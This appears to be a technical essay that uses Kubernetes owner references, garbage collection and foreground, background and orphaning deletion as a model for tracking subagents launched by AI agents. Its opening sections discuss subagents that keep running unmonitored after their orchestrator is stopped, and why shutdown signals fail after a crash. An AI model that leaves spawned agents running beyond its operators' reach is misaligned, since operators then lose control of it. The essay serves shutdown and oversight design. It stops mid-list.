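# Owner references and cascading deletion in Kubernetes as a model for spawned AI agents

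## Spawned agents and the Kubernetes terms needed to discuss them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. Some agents can also launch other agents and give them parts of the job. A shutdown can then fail because an operator terminates the supervising agent, but the agents it launched keep running unmonitored with the credentials and tools they already had.

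Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across clusters of machines, has to handle a similar problem. Many items on a cluster exist only to serve another item, and a person who deletes that item usually wants its helpers deleted too. Kubernetes therefore stores an owner reference in each helper's record, naming the item the helper belongs to, and uses these references to decide what to delete. An obvious proposal is to keep the same kind of record for agents. Judging this proposal requires a fairly exact account of the failure and a few Kubernetes terms.

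### The failure and the controls proposed for it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) lists the failure as "unauthorised sub-agent instances". The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. In the failure it describes, a supervisor launches subagents and delegates tasks to them, somebody terminates the supervisor, and the subagents keep running "invisibly and ungoverned". This can happen even when one organisation controls every agent involved, so a lack of authority over the subagents does not explain it.

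The report uses the word "unauthorised" because it classes the problem under authorisation, the practice of ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal (the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts). Where agents can create other agents, this practice includes giving each new agent a suitably narrow share of its creator's permissions and governing it for as long as it exists. A subagent that outlives its supervisor has escaped that governance. The label is a little strong, though, because terminating a supervisor does not by itself revoke a subagent's permissions, and a team might reasonably want a long data-processing job to finish after the agent that started it has stopped. *Orphaned agent* is a more neutral term for any agent still running after the agent that launched it has stopped, whether or not anyone intended this.

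The failure can arise only in deployments where agents can spawn subagents. Reid and colleagues treat it as a sign of a gap in how the organisation manages its agents' identities and lifecycles. Identity matters because a platform may run many copies of one agent specification, each with its own context, and an operator cannot tell which copy to stop from a log that names only the specification. In a separate discussion of tracing faults, Reid and colleagues ask for persistent identifiers that distinguish individual copies, which a shutdown also needs. Lifecycle management covers the end of an agent's run as well as its start, and they hold that an interruption of the parent should propagate to the agents below it. That requires both identifiers and some component that records which agent launched which.

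The report selects three controls. It classes the first, recursive shutdown, as prevention. When an orchestrator shuts down, it signals its subagents to shut down too. Because this relies on the orchestrator, it suits an orderly stop but is much less dependable after a crash, since a crashed program sends no signals. The other two controls aim at recovery, which means limiting the harm once the failure is under way. A time limit on each agent's life ensures that an orphaned agent eventually stops, although a limit long enough for real work also lets an orphan run for a long time. Platform-wide ceilings on concurrent subagents, API calls and resource consumption restrict what orphaned agents can do without ending any of them. Reid and colleagues offer these controls as a selection and leave the choice to the deploying organisation. They do not include a stored record of launches, even though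 recursive shutdown requires a list of subagents.

The report is evidence that specialists consider this failure plausible, but how often it happens is unclear. The passage cites no incident and gives no estimate of frequency. The report concludes from consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups that organisations in mid-2026 rarely build systems of explicitly connected agents, except in commercial coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. The precondition for orphaned agents therefore exists in a widely used class of product.

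Reid and colleagues take the idea of recursive shutdown from OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, which argues that the ability to turn off an agent should extend to every subagent it has started. In the Australian report, the orchestrator passes the shutdown signal on. OpenAI instead asks that the original user be able to terminate all spawned subagents gracefully, a requirement that does not depend on the orchestrator still running to relay the signal. The paper does not explain how to meet this requirement. It lists as an open question how the companies that deploy agents can ensure that agents spawn only subagents that someone can turn off in the same way. It suggests that deployers or chip owners may need to keep track of roughly which agent jobs they are running, with some loss of privacy.

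To stop gracefully, an agent's unfinished work has to be dealt with. In OpenAI's example, someone stops an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has sent two of the invitations. The paper's remedy is a fallback prepared in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. Subagents make this harder, because each may be partway through a different task when it is stopped.

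Stanford Law School's legal commentary *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (March 2026) says, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." It criticizes a set of risk-management guidelines for agents from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as the termination of a single entity. The commentary argues that an agent is no longer a single entity once it has delegated tasks, handed out API keys (the credentials that let a program use a service) and started parallel threads of work. A key remains valid after the agent that distributed it has stopped. The commentary reports no tests of its argument, and its author is recommending his own catalogue of 48 controls. For this problem he names a kill switch, a rollback and quarantine procedure, protections on messages between agents, and limits on rate and scope. As he describes them, none includes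 a list of which agent launched which, so an operator would still have to find the subagents before stopping them.

### A launch tree of six agents

A small example makes the possible failures easier to separate. An *orchestrator* is an agent that launches other agents and gives them work, and a *subagent* is an agent that another agent launched. One agent can be both. Suppose a software team asks an orchestrator, O, to move an application to a new database. O launches A to convert the code, B to copy the data and C to rewrite the documentation. A finds the code too large for one agent and launches D and E to take half each. Drawn from the top down, the launches form a tree:

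```
O
├── A
│   ├── D
│   └── E
├── B
└── C
```

There are six agents and five launches. What remains after a stop depends on who sends a signal to whom.

| Event | Agents still running | Orphaned agents |
|---|---|---|
| The operator terminates O, and O sends no signal | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| O signals A, B and C, which stop without passing the signal on | D, E | D, E |
| O signals A, B and C, and A signals D and E before stopping | none | none |
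| A crashes; later the operator stops O, which signals A, B and C | D, E | D, E |

In the first case D and E are not strictly orphaned, because A, which launched them, is still running, but they are part of a job whose top has gone. A clean-up program that looked only for orphaned agents would find A, B and C on its first pass, and D and E only after it had stopped A.

The crash of A is the harder case. Every agent behaves as designed until the crash, and O does everything recursive shutdown requires. But O may never have had any information about D and E. If only A held that information, in its own memory, the crash erased it, and O's signal now goes to a program that no longer exists. Better signalling by O would not help, because the fact that A launched D and E would have to have been recorded outside A before the crash.

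It also matters which agent spawned which. An operator who decides that the code conversion has gone wrong may want to stop A, D and E while O, B and C continue. A list of all six agents labeled "database job" would let the operator stop everything, but it would not show which agents belong to the code conversion.

### What Kubernetes stores and what it runs

A Kubernetes cluster has a control plane, which manages the cluster's overall state, and worker nodes, the machines that run the software. Kubernetes records this state in *objects*. The Kubernetes documentation calls an object a "record of intent". A user specifies what should exist, and Kubernetes then works continuously to create and maintain it. Nearly every object has a spec, which describes the desired state, and a status, which Kubernetes updates to describe the current state.

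Users and programs read and change objects through the *API server*. The API server keeps all of its data in a database called etcd, according to the Kubernetes documentation. This data is the cluster's *stored state*. A *controller* is a program that watches part of the stored state and acts when the current state differs from the desired state. Controllers mostly act by creating, changing and deleting objects, also through the API server.

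A *namespace* is a named division of the cluster in which two objects of the same kind cannot share a name. It can hold only one Pod called myapp-1234, but it can also hold a Deployment with that name. After the Pod is deleted, a new Pod can use its name. Kubernetes also gives every object a UID, an identifier unique over the life of the cluster, which distinguishes the old Pod from the new one. Agent platforms need a similar identifier if an orchestrator can launch one subagent called "researcher" in the morning and another in the afternoon.

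Kubernetes has many kinds of object, including Pods, ReplicaSets and Deployments. A container is a packaged program that runs in isolation from other programs on its machine, and a *Pod* describes one or more containers that run together on one node. A *ReplicaSet* describes how many identical Pods there should be. A *Deployment* manages ReplicaSets so that a team can move from one version of its software to the next. If a user creates a Deployment that asks for three replicas, one controller creates a ReplicaSet for it, and another creates three Pods for the ReplicaSet. If one of the Pods fails, Kubernetes starts a replacement.

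Because of this correction, a user who deletes one of the three Pods but leaves the ReplicaSet in place will soon have three Pods again. To end the work for good, the user has to remove the record that specifies it, here the ReplicaSet, and something then has to remove the Pods.

The example involves five objects: a Deployment, a ReplicaSet and three Pods. All five are records, and only the Pods have containers, which are what actually run. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* page explains that after the control plane assigns a Pod to a node, a program on that node called the kubelet starts creating the Pod's containers. Until then, the Pod exists only in the stored state. When a user asks the API server to delete the Pod, its containers get time to finish cleanly (30 seconds by default), and the record normally disappears only after the Pod has stopped running on its node.

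A Pod's record in the API server does not always match what is running. When a user force-deletes a Pod, Kubernetes does not wait for the kubelet to confirm that the Pod has terminated, according to its *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* page. The record may then be gone while the container is still running. A broken network connection causes the opposite mismatch, in which the record remains, marked for deletion, until the kubelet reconnects and can complete the deletion. Such mismatches are the main issue for agents. An agent runs as a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and carries out the actions that come back. Deleting the program's database entry does not stop it unless some other program reads the change and ends the process.

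The comparison between agents and Kubernetes objects is also inexact because a ReplicaSet owns its Pods without having launched them. The ReplicaSet is an inert entry in a database, and a controller that serves every ReplicaSet in the cluster launches the Pods. O, by contrast, is a running program that starts A, B and C itself. An agent platform that copied Kubernetes would have to decide whether its ownership record means "O launched A" or "A should not exist without O". Usually both are true, but only the first would be true of a subagent that a team wants to keep running after its orchestrator has finished.

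The word "orphan" means different things in the two fields for much the same reason. On Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* page, orphan objects are the dependents left behind when Kubernetes deletes their owner, an outcome users can request. These objects are records, whereas an orphaned agent is a process, possibly one that no record describes.

For the database job, a Kubernetes-style store would hold six entries, one per agent, with five links between them. It would sit outside the agents, so the record that A launched D and E would survive if A crashed. Someone would still have to create the entries, keep them accurate and make sure that deleting an entry ends the agent's process. Would a stored record of which agent launched which ensure that a stop reaches all six?

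## How Kubernetes records who owns an object

Whether a stop reaches all six agents depends first on what the ownership record contains and where it is stored. In Kubernetes, an owner reference is a few lines of metadata on the *dependent* that identify its *owner*. Several details of the format exist because Kubernetes developers ran into specific problems that an agent platform could easily have too.

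### The six fields

Suppose a Deployment called myapp has one ReplicaSet, which has one Pod. Cut down to the relevant lines, and with UIDs shortened to four digits, the three records look like this:

```yaml
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: myapp
  uid: "1111"                # no ownerReferences: top of the chain
---
kind: ReplicaSet
metadata:
  name: myapp-7c9f
  uid: "2222"
  ownerReferences:
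  - apiVersion: apps/v1
    kind: Deployment
    name: myapp
    uid: "1111"              # the Deployment's UID
    controller: true
    blockOwnerDeletion: true
---
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: myapp-7c9f-x2kqp
  uid: "3333"
  ownerReferences:
  - apiVersion: apps/v1
    kind: ReplicaSet
    name: myapp-7c9f
    uid: "2222"              # the ReplicaSet's UID
    controller: true
    blockOwnerDeletion: true
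```

Each owner reference goes back only one generation, so the Pod's record does not mention the Deployment. A program that starts from the Pod has to read the ReplicaSet's record to find the Deployment.

According to Kubernetes' *OwnerReference* page, every owner reference must have four fields. `kind` is the owner's type, `apiVersion` is the group and version of the Kubernetes API that defines that type, and `name` and `uid` identify the specific object. Two other true-or-false fields are optional. `controller: true` marks the owner that manages the dependent, and `blockOwnerDeletion: true` lets the dependent delay its owner's removal during foreground deletion. Only a user with permission to delete the owner may set `blockOwnerDeletion`. The first draft of the design did not have this field. According to the Kubernetes proposal that added it, a user allowed to update a single object could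 have used an owner reference to block the deletion of other objects.

The `kind` field alone does not determine the address a program needs to fetch an object from the API server. Kubernetes' *KEP-2336* (2019), an enhancement proposal, says that finding the address takes upwards of 20 calls to the server and yields only an approximation of what the user meant. This mostly works, but it is slow and vulnerable to network failures. If the field contains a kind that exists but is the wrong one, the garbage collector (the controller that deletes dependents whose owners are gone) deletes the dependent immediately. If the kind does not exist, the garbage collector reports an error and waits. The proposal would have added an optional `resource` field to remove the guesswork, but the tracking issue, *OwnerReference Resource Field*, went stale, and the current definition still has six fields.

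Kubernetes automatically fills in the owner reference for dependents of its built-in workload types, including Deployments, ReplicaSets and Jobs, according to its *Owners and Dependents* page. Users can also write one by hand. Developers who build their own controllers have to add it themselves, according to the documentation for kube.rs, a Rust library for writing controllers. Kubernetes does not infer ownership from which program created an object, so if an agent created a Pod through the API server without the reference, the Pod would have no owner.

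### Why the dependent holds the pointer

The ReplicaSet's record specifies how many Pods there should be but does not list them. Instead, each Pod's record contains a reference to its ReplicaSet, so Kubernetes can save a new Pod and its ownership link in one write. If the ReplicaSet kept a list, every launch would need a second write to the list, and a crash between the two writes would leave either a Pod missing from the list or an entry for a Pod that does not exist.

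*ControllerRef proposal* (2017), a design document by the Kubernetes developers gmarek and enisoc, rejects keeping the links between objects and their controllers only in the memory of the Controller Manager, the process that runs Kubernetes' built-in controllers. A crash of that process could have reshuffled many objects among their controllers. The proposal instead stores each link in the object itself, so that controllers running as separate programs, including ones written outside the Kubernetes project, can read it. This also lets a program find a Pod's controller without listing every controller in the cluster.

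In the database job, the records for D and E would each contain A's UID, so O or an operator could still find both agents after A crashed.

Finding an owner's dependents requires checking the references of every object in the cluster, unless some program maintains an index, as the garbage collector does. Alibaba Cloud's *Kubernetes GC in v1.3* quotes the original design, in which the garbage collector scans all objects when it starts and builds a graph from their owner references. It then updates the graph as objects are created and deleted. The design describes the component that does this updating as "for optimization, not for correctness". The garbage collector can check whether to delete a dependent without the graph. It looks up each owner listed in the dependent's references and, if none of them exists, asks the API server to delete the dependent. If the garbage collector crashes and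 loses its graph, it can build a new one from the stored objects.

This replaced a process similar to recursive shutdown. When the developers designed foreground deletion, kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, still deleted a Deployment and its dependents itself. According to the Kubernetes proposal, kubectl found every ReplicaSet with matching labels, scaled each to zero Pods, waited, deleted the ReplicaSets and finally deleted the Deployment. This required kubectl to keep running on the user's side until every step was done. Two aims of the original design were to move this work to the server and to put it in one place instead of spreading it across controllers.

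### Reused names

An owner reference includes the owner's UID as well as its name. If a ReplicaSet called frontend is deleted and a new one is created with the same name, the new one does not become the owner of any objects the old one left behind, because it has a different UID. Later updates cannot change that UID.

Controllers use UIDs to identify the objects they own. Kubernetes' *controller ref manager* compares the UID in an object's controller reference with the controller's own UID, and ignores the object if the two differ. Pods left over from the old frontend therefore do not count towards the new one's target. Their owner no longer exists, so the garbage collector will delete them.

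The name is still useful because Kubernetes indexed its stored objects by name when the developers designed this mechanism. A program can look up the owner by name, then check the UID to confirm that it has found the original object and not a later one with the same name.

Kubernetes developers reasoned in a list of planned improvements that nobody can predict an object's UID and put it in a reference before the object exists. So if the API server reports that an owner does not exist, that owner never will, and the garbage collector can safely remember the answer. For the same reason, the owner's record must exist before any dependent can refer to it. An agent platform that copied this design would need to register the orchestrator's identity before the orchestrator launched anything.

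### Several owners, one controller

The `ownerReferences` field is a list, so an object can have more than one owner. According to Kubernetes' *ObjectMeta* page, the garbage collector deletes it only when every owner on the list has gone. At most one entry may have `controller: true`, and the API server rejects an update that would add another. ("Controller" here means an object such as a ReplicaSet, although the program that acts for it goes by the same name.)

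Kubernetes introduced the single controller to stop several controllers from trying to manage the same object. Before then, a ReplicaSet found its Pods with a *selector*, a condition on the *labels* that users attach to objects. A label is a key and a value, such as `tier: frontend`, and any number of objects can carry the same one. If a ReplicaSet and a ReplicationController (its older equivalent) had selectors that matched the same Pods, both tried to manage them. *ControllerRef proposal* (gmarek, May 2016), the first draft of the 2017 document, reports "exploding memory" in the Controller Manager as a result. Existing tie-breaks favoured the oldest controller, but they did not work between controllers of different types.

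The 2017 version sets three rules. A controller should mark whatever it creates as its own, and it may claim an object that has no controller. It should not edit or delete an object it does not own. It also should not count such an object towards its target, so a ReplicaSet with a target of three Pods cannot include a Pod that belongs to another ReplicaSet.

The `controller` field determines which owner may manage the object. The garbage collector ignores this field and treats all owners equally when deciding whether to delete the object. The developers considered putting the controller in a separate field outside the list of owners, but decided against it because the two fields would have interacted in complicated ways during deletion and adoption.

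Neither field records who launched the object. Kubernetes had a separate annotation for that, `kubernetes.io/created-by`, and gmarek and enisoc proposed using the controller reference instead wherever a program needed to know who controls an object now. An agent platform should probably record both who launched an agent and who controls it now. An investigator who asks why D exists needs to know that A launched it, even if the platform has since put D under another orchestrator.

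If two orchestrators both owned C, the agent that rewrites documentation, stopping one of them would leave C running. That is sensible for a shared service, but somebody who stops O in an emergency may expect C to stop too.

### Labels and ownership

Kubernetes has owner references even though labels can already group objects and selectors can find them. The documentation explains why with the example of a Service, which gives a group of Pods a stable network address. Kubernetes keeps the Pods' individual addresses in objects called EndpointSlices, and a large Service may have several.

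Kubernetes' *Endpoint slices* page describes three markings on a typical slice. The label `kubernetes.io/service-name` holds the name of the Service, so that a program can quickly list all of that Service's slices. The label `endpointslice.kubernetes.io/managed-by` identifies the program that maintains the slice, because programs other than the built-in controller may create slices. The owner reference records that the slice belongs to the Service and is the only one of the three that the garbage collector uses.

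The service-name label and the owner reference both link a slice to its Service, but only the owner reference identifies a specific Service object. If somebody deleted the Service and created a new one with the same name, an old slice that had not yet disappeared would still match by label, but its owner reference would contain the deleted Service's UID. Labels are also meant for overlapping groups. One Pod can belong to the front end, the test environment and a particular team, and deleting one of these groups should not necessarily delete the Pod.

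### Adoption and release

Kubernetes kept selectors when it added controller references. In the 2016 draft, a controller owns an object only if its selector matches the object and the object's controller reference points to it. If the selector and the reference become inconsistent, the controller corrects this by adopting or releasing the object.

A controller adopts an object by adding to the object a reference that points back to the controller. gmarek sets three conditions: the labels match the selector, the object has no controller, and nobody has already asked Kubernetes to delete it. The controller must also not be being deleted itself, or it could take back Pods that a user had just asked to keep. If several controllers try to adopt the same object at once, the first to write its reference adopts it, and the API server rejects the others because they would be adding a second controller.

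A controller releases an object by removing its own owner reference from it, which happens when somebody changes the object's labels so that the selector no longer matches. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* page recommends this as a way to take a misbehaving Pod out of service for debugging. The Pod keeps running and the ReplicaSet creates a replacement. If the released Pod had no other owner, it now has none, and deleting the ReplicaSet later will not remove it.

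The same page gives an example of unwanted adoption. A ReplicaSet called frontend is set to maintain three Pods with the label `tier: frontend`. A user creates two more Pods by hand, pod1 and pod2, which have that label but run a different program. If the ReplicaSet already has its three Pods, it adopts the new ones, which brings its total to five, and terminates them within about a second. If the user creates pod1 and pod2 before the ReplicaSet, it adopts both and creates only one Pod of its own, so two of its three Pods run a program that its template does not describe.

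Some controllers have stricter adoption rules. A StatefulSet, which manages Pods that rely on fixed names to find each other, adopts a Pod only if its name fits the expected pattern. But gmarek and enisoc still class overlapping selectors as a user error and warn that they can separate related objects, possibly causing loss of application data.

Adoption lets a user replace a ReplicaSet while keeping its Pods running. The user deletes the ReplicaSet with orphaning deletion, which keeps its Pods and removes their references to it, and then creates a replacement with the same selector. The replacement adopts the running Pods but does not change them to fit a new template. An agent platform might want something similar when an orchestrator fails while its subagents are doing useful work. Copying the automatic match on labels would be unwise, because a badly chosen tag could then move a subagent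 to a different orchestrator. A transfer that names the subagent's UID and the new orchestrator would avoid this.

### The namespace rule

An owner reference has no field for a namespace, although names are unique only within one. Kubernetes can leave it out because an object in a namespace may be owned only by another object in the same namespace or by a *cluster-scoped* object, which belongs to no namespace (such as the record for one of the cluster's machines). A cluster-scoped object may have only cluster-scoped owners. Kubernetes forbids references across namespaces "by design" and treats an owner in another namespace as absent, so it can delete the dependent.

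A chain of owners can therefore lead from a namespaced object to a cluster-scoped one, but not from there into a different namespace. Teams often use namespaces to separate users and their permissions, so the restriction could matter for agents. Suppose the software team puts B in its own namespace because B holds the database credentials. O's record could no longer own B's. The team would have to create a cluster-scoped record for the whole job and make it an owner of both records, or stop B some other way.

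### Cluster API's ownership table

Cluster API, a Kubernetes project for creating and running whole clusters, shows how much care it takes to keep these links reliable. It represents a new cluster and each of its machines as objects in an existing cluster, and it relies on owner references to remove them all when a user deletes the top one. Cluster API's *Owner References* page, in the edition for release 1.6.3, lists the owner of every type of object the project uses. Some of the rows are:

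| Object | Owner | Is the owner its controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | none | n/a |
| MachineDeployment | Cluster | no |
| MachineSet | MachineDeployment | yes |
| Machine | MachineSet or KubeadmControlPlane, whichever created it | yes |
| InfrastructureMachine | Machine | yes |
| ClusterResourceSetBinding | one or more ClusterResourceSets | no |

The first four rows follow the same pattern as a Deployment, its ReplicaSets and their Pods, with one more level on top. An InfrastructureMachine holds the details a particular cloud provider needs for one machine. A machine whose record has no owner could outlast its cluster and keep costing money.

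Cluster API's main precaution is to create every object with an owner reference, "to prevent leaking objects". Otherwise, a program could create an object, crash and never add the reference. A controller may replace the first owner once a more suitable one exists. The equivalent for agents would be a platform that does not start a subagent until it has recorded an owner for it.

References can also go missing later. According to the page, the backup tool Velero may delete them, so Cluster API's controllers have to restore them. The controllers also have to keep the `apiVersion` field up to date, because garbage collection can fail once Kubernetes stops serving an old version of the API. The project discourages unnecessary references and treats several owners on one object as an exception.

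Automated tests cover almost every row in the table. Cluster API's table for release 1.5 still listed "unknown" for whether a MachinePool's owner was its controller, with a note that no test covered it. By release 1.6.3, the table had an answer and the note was gone. The tests are useful because a missing owner reference causes no trouble while the cluster is running. Without them, the first sign of a missing reference may be a machine that remains after somebody deletes its cluster.

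## Foreground, background and orphaning deletion

Owner references have no effect until a program acts on them. When somebody deletes a Deployment, the garbage collector handles its ReplicaSet and Pods according to the delete request's `propagationPolicy`, which can be `Background`, `Foreground` or `Orphan`. Background and foreground deletion are both forms of *cascading deletion*, in which deleting an owner also deletes its dependents. They usually remove the same records, but in opposite orders. Orphaning deletion removes the owner and keeps the dependents.

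### How the garbage collector decides

The garbage collector has a *graph builder*, which tracks the links between objects, and a set of workers, which send delete and update requests to the API server. Kubernetes' *package garbagecollector*, the developer documentation for the code in version 1.33 (April 2025), describes how they work together:

1. The collector gets a list of object types from the API server and watches every type that supports deleting, listing and watching. It checks periodically for new types, because a cluster can gain types while it is running.
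2. The graph builder receives each change (an object created, updated or deleted) and updates the graph.
3. If a change means that an object may have lost its last owner, the graph builder puts the object in a queue called `attemptToDelete`. If a user has requested orphaning deletion of an object, the graph builder puts that object in a different queue, `attemptToOrphan`.
4. Workers take objects from the two queues and send the API server whatever delete or update requests are needed.

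The graph is a map from each object's UID to a node that describes the object. In the source code for the graph, Kubernetes (2016) gives each node these parts:

| Part of the node | Contents |
|---|---|
| `identity` | The object's API version, kind, name, UID and namespace |
| `owners` | The object's owner references, as the graph builder last recorded them |
| `dependents` | The nodes of all objects that name this one as an owner |
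| `beingDeleted` | Whether the object's deletion has begun |
| `deletingDependents` | Whether the object is in foreground deletion and waiting for its dependents |
| `virtual` | Whether the graph builder added the node without ever receiving a report of the object |

The `dependents` field reverses the links in the stored records, so a worker can go from a ReplicaSet to its Pods without searching the whole cluster. The `owners` field lets the graph builder detect when an update has removed a reference, as when a ReplicaSet releases a Pod. The `virtual` flag marks a placeholder for an owner. If a Pod enters the graph before its ReplicaSet does, the graph builder uses a placeholder for the ReplicaSet until it receives a report of the real one.

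`beingDeleted` can change from false to true but never back. A comment in the code calls deletion a "one way trip", and no function resets the flag. An operator who uses foreground deletion on the wrong Deployment cannot cancel it, even though the Deployment's record still exists.

Only the graph builder writes to the graph, and it processes one change at a time. Several workers read the graph while it is changing, so a worker's list of dependents can be out of date as soon as the worker has it. For this reason the graph only supplies candidates for deletion. Before deleting a candidate, a worker checks its owners with the API server. Simplified, the rule is:

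```
for each object X in attemptToDelete:
    if X has no owner references:
        keep X
    look up every owner that X names, by name and UID
    if at least one of them is live:
        keep X
    otherwise:
        send a request to delete X
```

An owner is not live if the API server has no object with that name and UID. According to the Kubernetes design document for foreground deletion, the garbage collector must also treat an owner in foreground deletion as absent. The owner's record stays in the database until its dependents are deleted, so if that record counted as a live owner, neither the dependents nor the owner would ever be deleted.

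A ReplicaSet with 1,000 Pods would need 1,000 lookups after its deletion, all with the same result. To avoid this repetition, Kubernetes developers proposed that the collector remember which owners are absent.

### Absent owners and missing references

The collector deletes the Pods left behind by a deleted ReplicaSet because their owner references name a ReplicaSet that no longer exists. The official documentation describes this rule loosely. In its wording, Kubernetes "checks for and deletes objects that no longer have owner references", and its example is these same Pods, which still have owner references. The version 1.34 edition of the page lists "Objects without owner references" among the things that Kubernetes cleans up.

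The collector does not delete every object without an owner reference. If it did, it would delete the Deployment in the running example, which nothing owns, and any Pod that a user had created by hand. Orphaning deletion would also be impossible, because it keeps objects by removing their owner references.

The wording has confused at least one user, who asks in the Kubernetes forum thread *Garbage Collector for objects without owner references* whether the collector ever considers such objects, and what happens to an object after somebody deletes its owner reference. The collector leaves the object alone in both cases, provided that it has no other owner references. The 2021 edition of the documentation more carefully described the targets as objects that once had an owner but no longer have one. But that description also fits a Pod that a ReplicaSet has released, which the collector does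 not delete. More accurately, the collector deletes an object if the object has at least one owner reference and none of the owners it refers to is live.

The words "at least one" also matter in any similar program, because a test that checks only whether all of an object's owners are absent would succeed for an object that lists no owners. The program would then delete every object at the top of a tree.

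This rule limits what the collector could do about orphaned agents. An agent with no recorded owner might be a legitimate orchestrator that a person started, or a subagent whose launch nobody recorded. Their records would look the same, so a collector that followed the Kubernetes rule would keep both.

### Background deletion

Take the Deployment myapp from the previous section (UID 1111), its ReplicaSet (UID 2222) and three Pods. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows the request a program sends for each policy. For background deletion of myapp, it would be:

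```
DELETE /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/default/deployments/myapp

{"kind": "DeleteOptions", "apiVersion": "v1",
 "propagationPolicy": "Background"}
```

A person can do the same thing with `kubectl delete deployment myapp --cascade=background`. Assuming that no other component has put a hold on any of the five objects, the deletion goes as follows:

1. The API server removes the Deployment's record immediately. Its reply has the status "Success" and includes the Deployment's name and UID.
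2. The graph builder receives a report of the removal, finds the ReplicaSet among the Deployment's dependents and puts it in `attemptToDelete`.
3. A worker looks up the Deployment with UID 1111, does not find it and sends a delete request for the ReplicaSet. The API server removes the ReplicaSet's record.
4. The same check on the Pods shows that their owner, UID 2222, is absent. The worker sends a delete request for each Pod.
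5. The kubelet stops the Pods' containers, and the Pods' records then disappear.

Midway through the deletion, myapp no longer appears in the list of Deployments, but its Pods may still be serving users. The "Success" in the reply means only that the Deployment's record is gone. The API server sends it before the garbage collector starts on the ReplicaSet.

In the database job, background deletion of O's record would produce the same kind of reply while all five subagents were still running. An operator who wanted to know whether they had stopped would have to look for each one separately, because O's record would no longer be there to start from.

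### Foreground deletion

Kubernetes developers added foreground deletion so that users could tell when a clean-up had finished. At the time, when a user deleted a group of Pods with kubectl, the command returned once all the Pods were terminating, although some might still have been running. Under this design, a clean-up is finished only when every dependent's record has gone from the database. The developers chose this definition because the disappearance of a Pod's record shows that the kubelet has released the Pod's resources, and because some users need to reuse the old names for new objects, which they cannot do while the old records exist.

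Foreground deletion relies on a *finalizer*, a named entry in an object's metadata that prevents the object's removal until some component has done its clean-up and removed the entry. The finalizer for this policy is `foregroundDeletion`. (The design document uses its planned name, `DeletingDependents`.) With `Foreground` in the request, the deletion of myapp goes as follows:

1. The API server updates the Deployment instead of removing it. It sets `metadata.deletionTimestamp` to the current time, adds the `foregroundDeletion` finalizer and replies with the updated record.
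2. The graph builder sets `deletingDependents` on the Deployment's node and queues the ReplicaSet.
3. A worker treats the Deployment as absent and sends a delete request for the ReplicaSet. This request also specifies foreground deletion, so the ReplicaSet gets its own timestamp and finalizer.
4. The collector treats the ReplicaSet as absent too and sends a delete request for each Pod. The kubelet stops the containers, and the Pods' records disappear one by one.
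5. Each time a Pod disappears, the graph builder puts the ReplicaSet back in the queue so that a worker can check whether any Pods are still blocking its removal. When none are left, the worker removes the ReplicaSet's finalizer, and the API server removes its record.
6. The ReplicaSet's disappearance puts the Deployment back in the queue. A worker finds no remaining dependents and removes the finalizer, and the Deployment's record disappears last.

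During step 4, the cluster still contains the Deployment and the ReplicaSet, both with a deletion timestamp, and any Pods that have not yet stopped. A script can therefore wait for the deletion to finish by repeatedly checking whether the Deployment's record still exists. The developers planned to have kubectl do this by default.

The timestamp on the ReplicaSet also stops its controller from replacing Pods while the collector deletes them. During step 4, the ReplicaSet's record still specifies three Pods, and the controller would normally replace any that disappeared. According to the design document, the controller ignores a ReplicaSet whose deletion has begun.

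This only works if the deletion starts high enough in the tree. Suppose a user deletes the ReplicaSet in the foreground but keeps the Deployment. According to the design, the Deployment's controller should wait for the old ReplicaSet to disappear and then create a new one. Similarly, if an operator stopped A but O still had instructions to get the code converted, O might launch another agent to do A's job.

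The collector also has to allow for a controller that is still working when the deletion begins. Many objects have a `generation` number, which increases when their specification changes, and an `observedGeneration` number, which records the latest version their controller has processed. If the controller is behind, the collector is designed to put the object back in the queue and check it again later. The developers call this precaution "best-effort" because the collector can still finish with an owner before it receives a report of a newly created dependent.

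Foreground deletion could also wait forever if two objects owned each other, because neither could be deleted until the other was gone. The design breaks such a circle by removing the finalizer from an object if the object and all of its owners have it. The developers admit that this test can detect a circle where there is none, as when a user deletes a ReplicaSet in the foreground and then does the same to its Deployment, so that both have the finalizer. They accepted this flaw because they regarded circular ownership as a user error. On a platform that sets each agent's owner at launch, a circle can form only if somebody can edit the links later, because an owner's record has to exist before its dependent's.

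### The effect of blockOwnerDeletion

In the foreground trace, the ReplicaSet waited for all three Pods because each Pod's owner reference included `blockOwnerDeletion: true`. When this field is true and the owner has the `foregroundDeletion` finalizer, the API server cannot remove the owner's record until the reference is gone. The field therefore has no effect on background deletion, and despite its name, it never stops anyone from starting to delete the owner.

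The `blockOwnerDeletion` field defaults to false. According to the Kubernetes documentation, controllers such as the Deployment and ReplicaSet controllers automatically set it to true when they write an owner reference. A user who writes a reference by hand has to add the field.

Suppose one of the three Pods has `blockOwnerDeletion: false` and takes 30 seconds to stop, while the others take five. The collector sends delete requests for all three. After five seconds, no blocking Pods remain, so the ReplicaSet's record disappears, and then the Deployment's. The slow Pod keeps running for another 25 seconds. Somebody waiting for the Deployment to disappear would conclude too early that everything had stopped.

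The code counts a dependent as blocking if it is in the node's `dependents` set and has an owner reference with both the owner's UID and `blockOwnerDeletion: true`. A dependent that is missing from the graph cannot block deletion, even if its record has the field. Kubernetes warns that this can happen with types the collector cannot list or watch, and with objects created while the owner is being deleted.

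An agent platform would probably want every subagent to block its owner's deletion by default. An operator who stops O needs to know when the last subagent has stopped, and if even one subagent lacked the field, O could disappear while that subagent was still running. However, a subagent that never stopped would keep O's record in the "being deleted" state indefinitely.

### Orphaning deletion

With `Orphan` in the request, the API server again updates the Deployment instead of removing it. It sets the deletion timestamp and adds a finalizer called `orphan`. The collector then works on the references:

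1. The graph builder puts the Deployment in `attemptToOrphan`.
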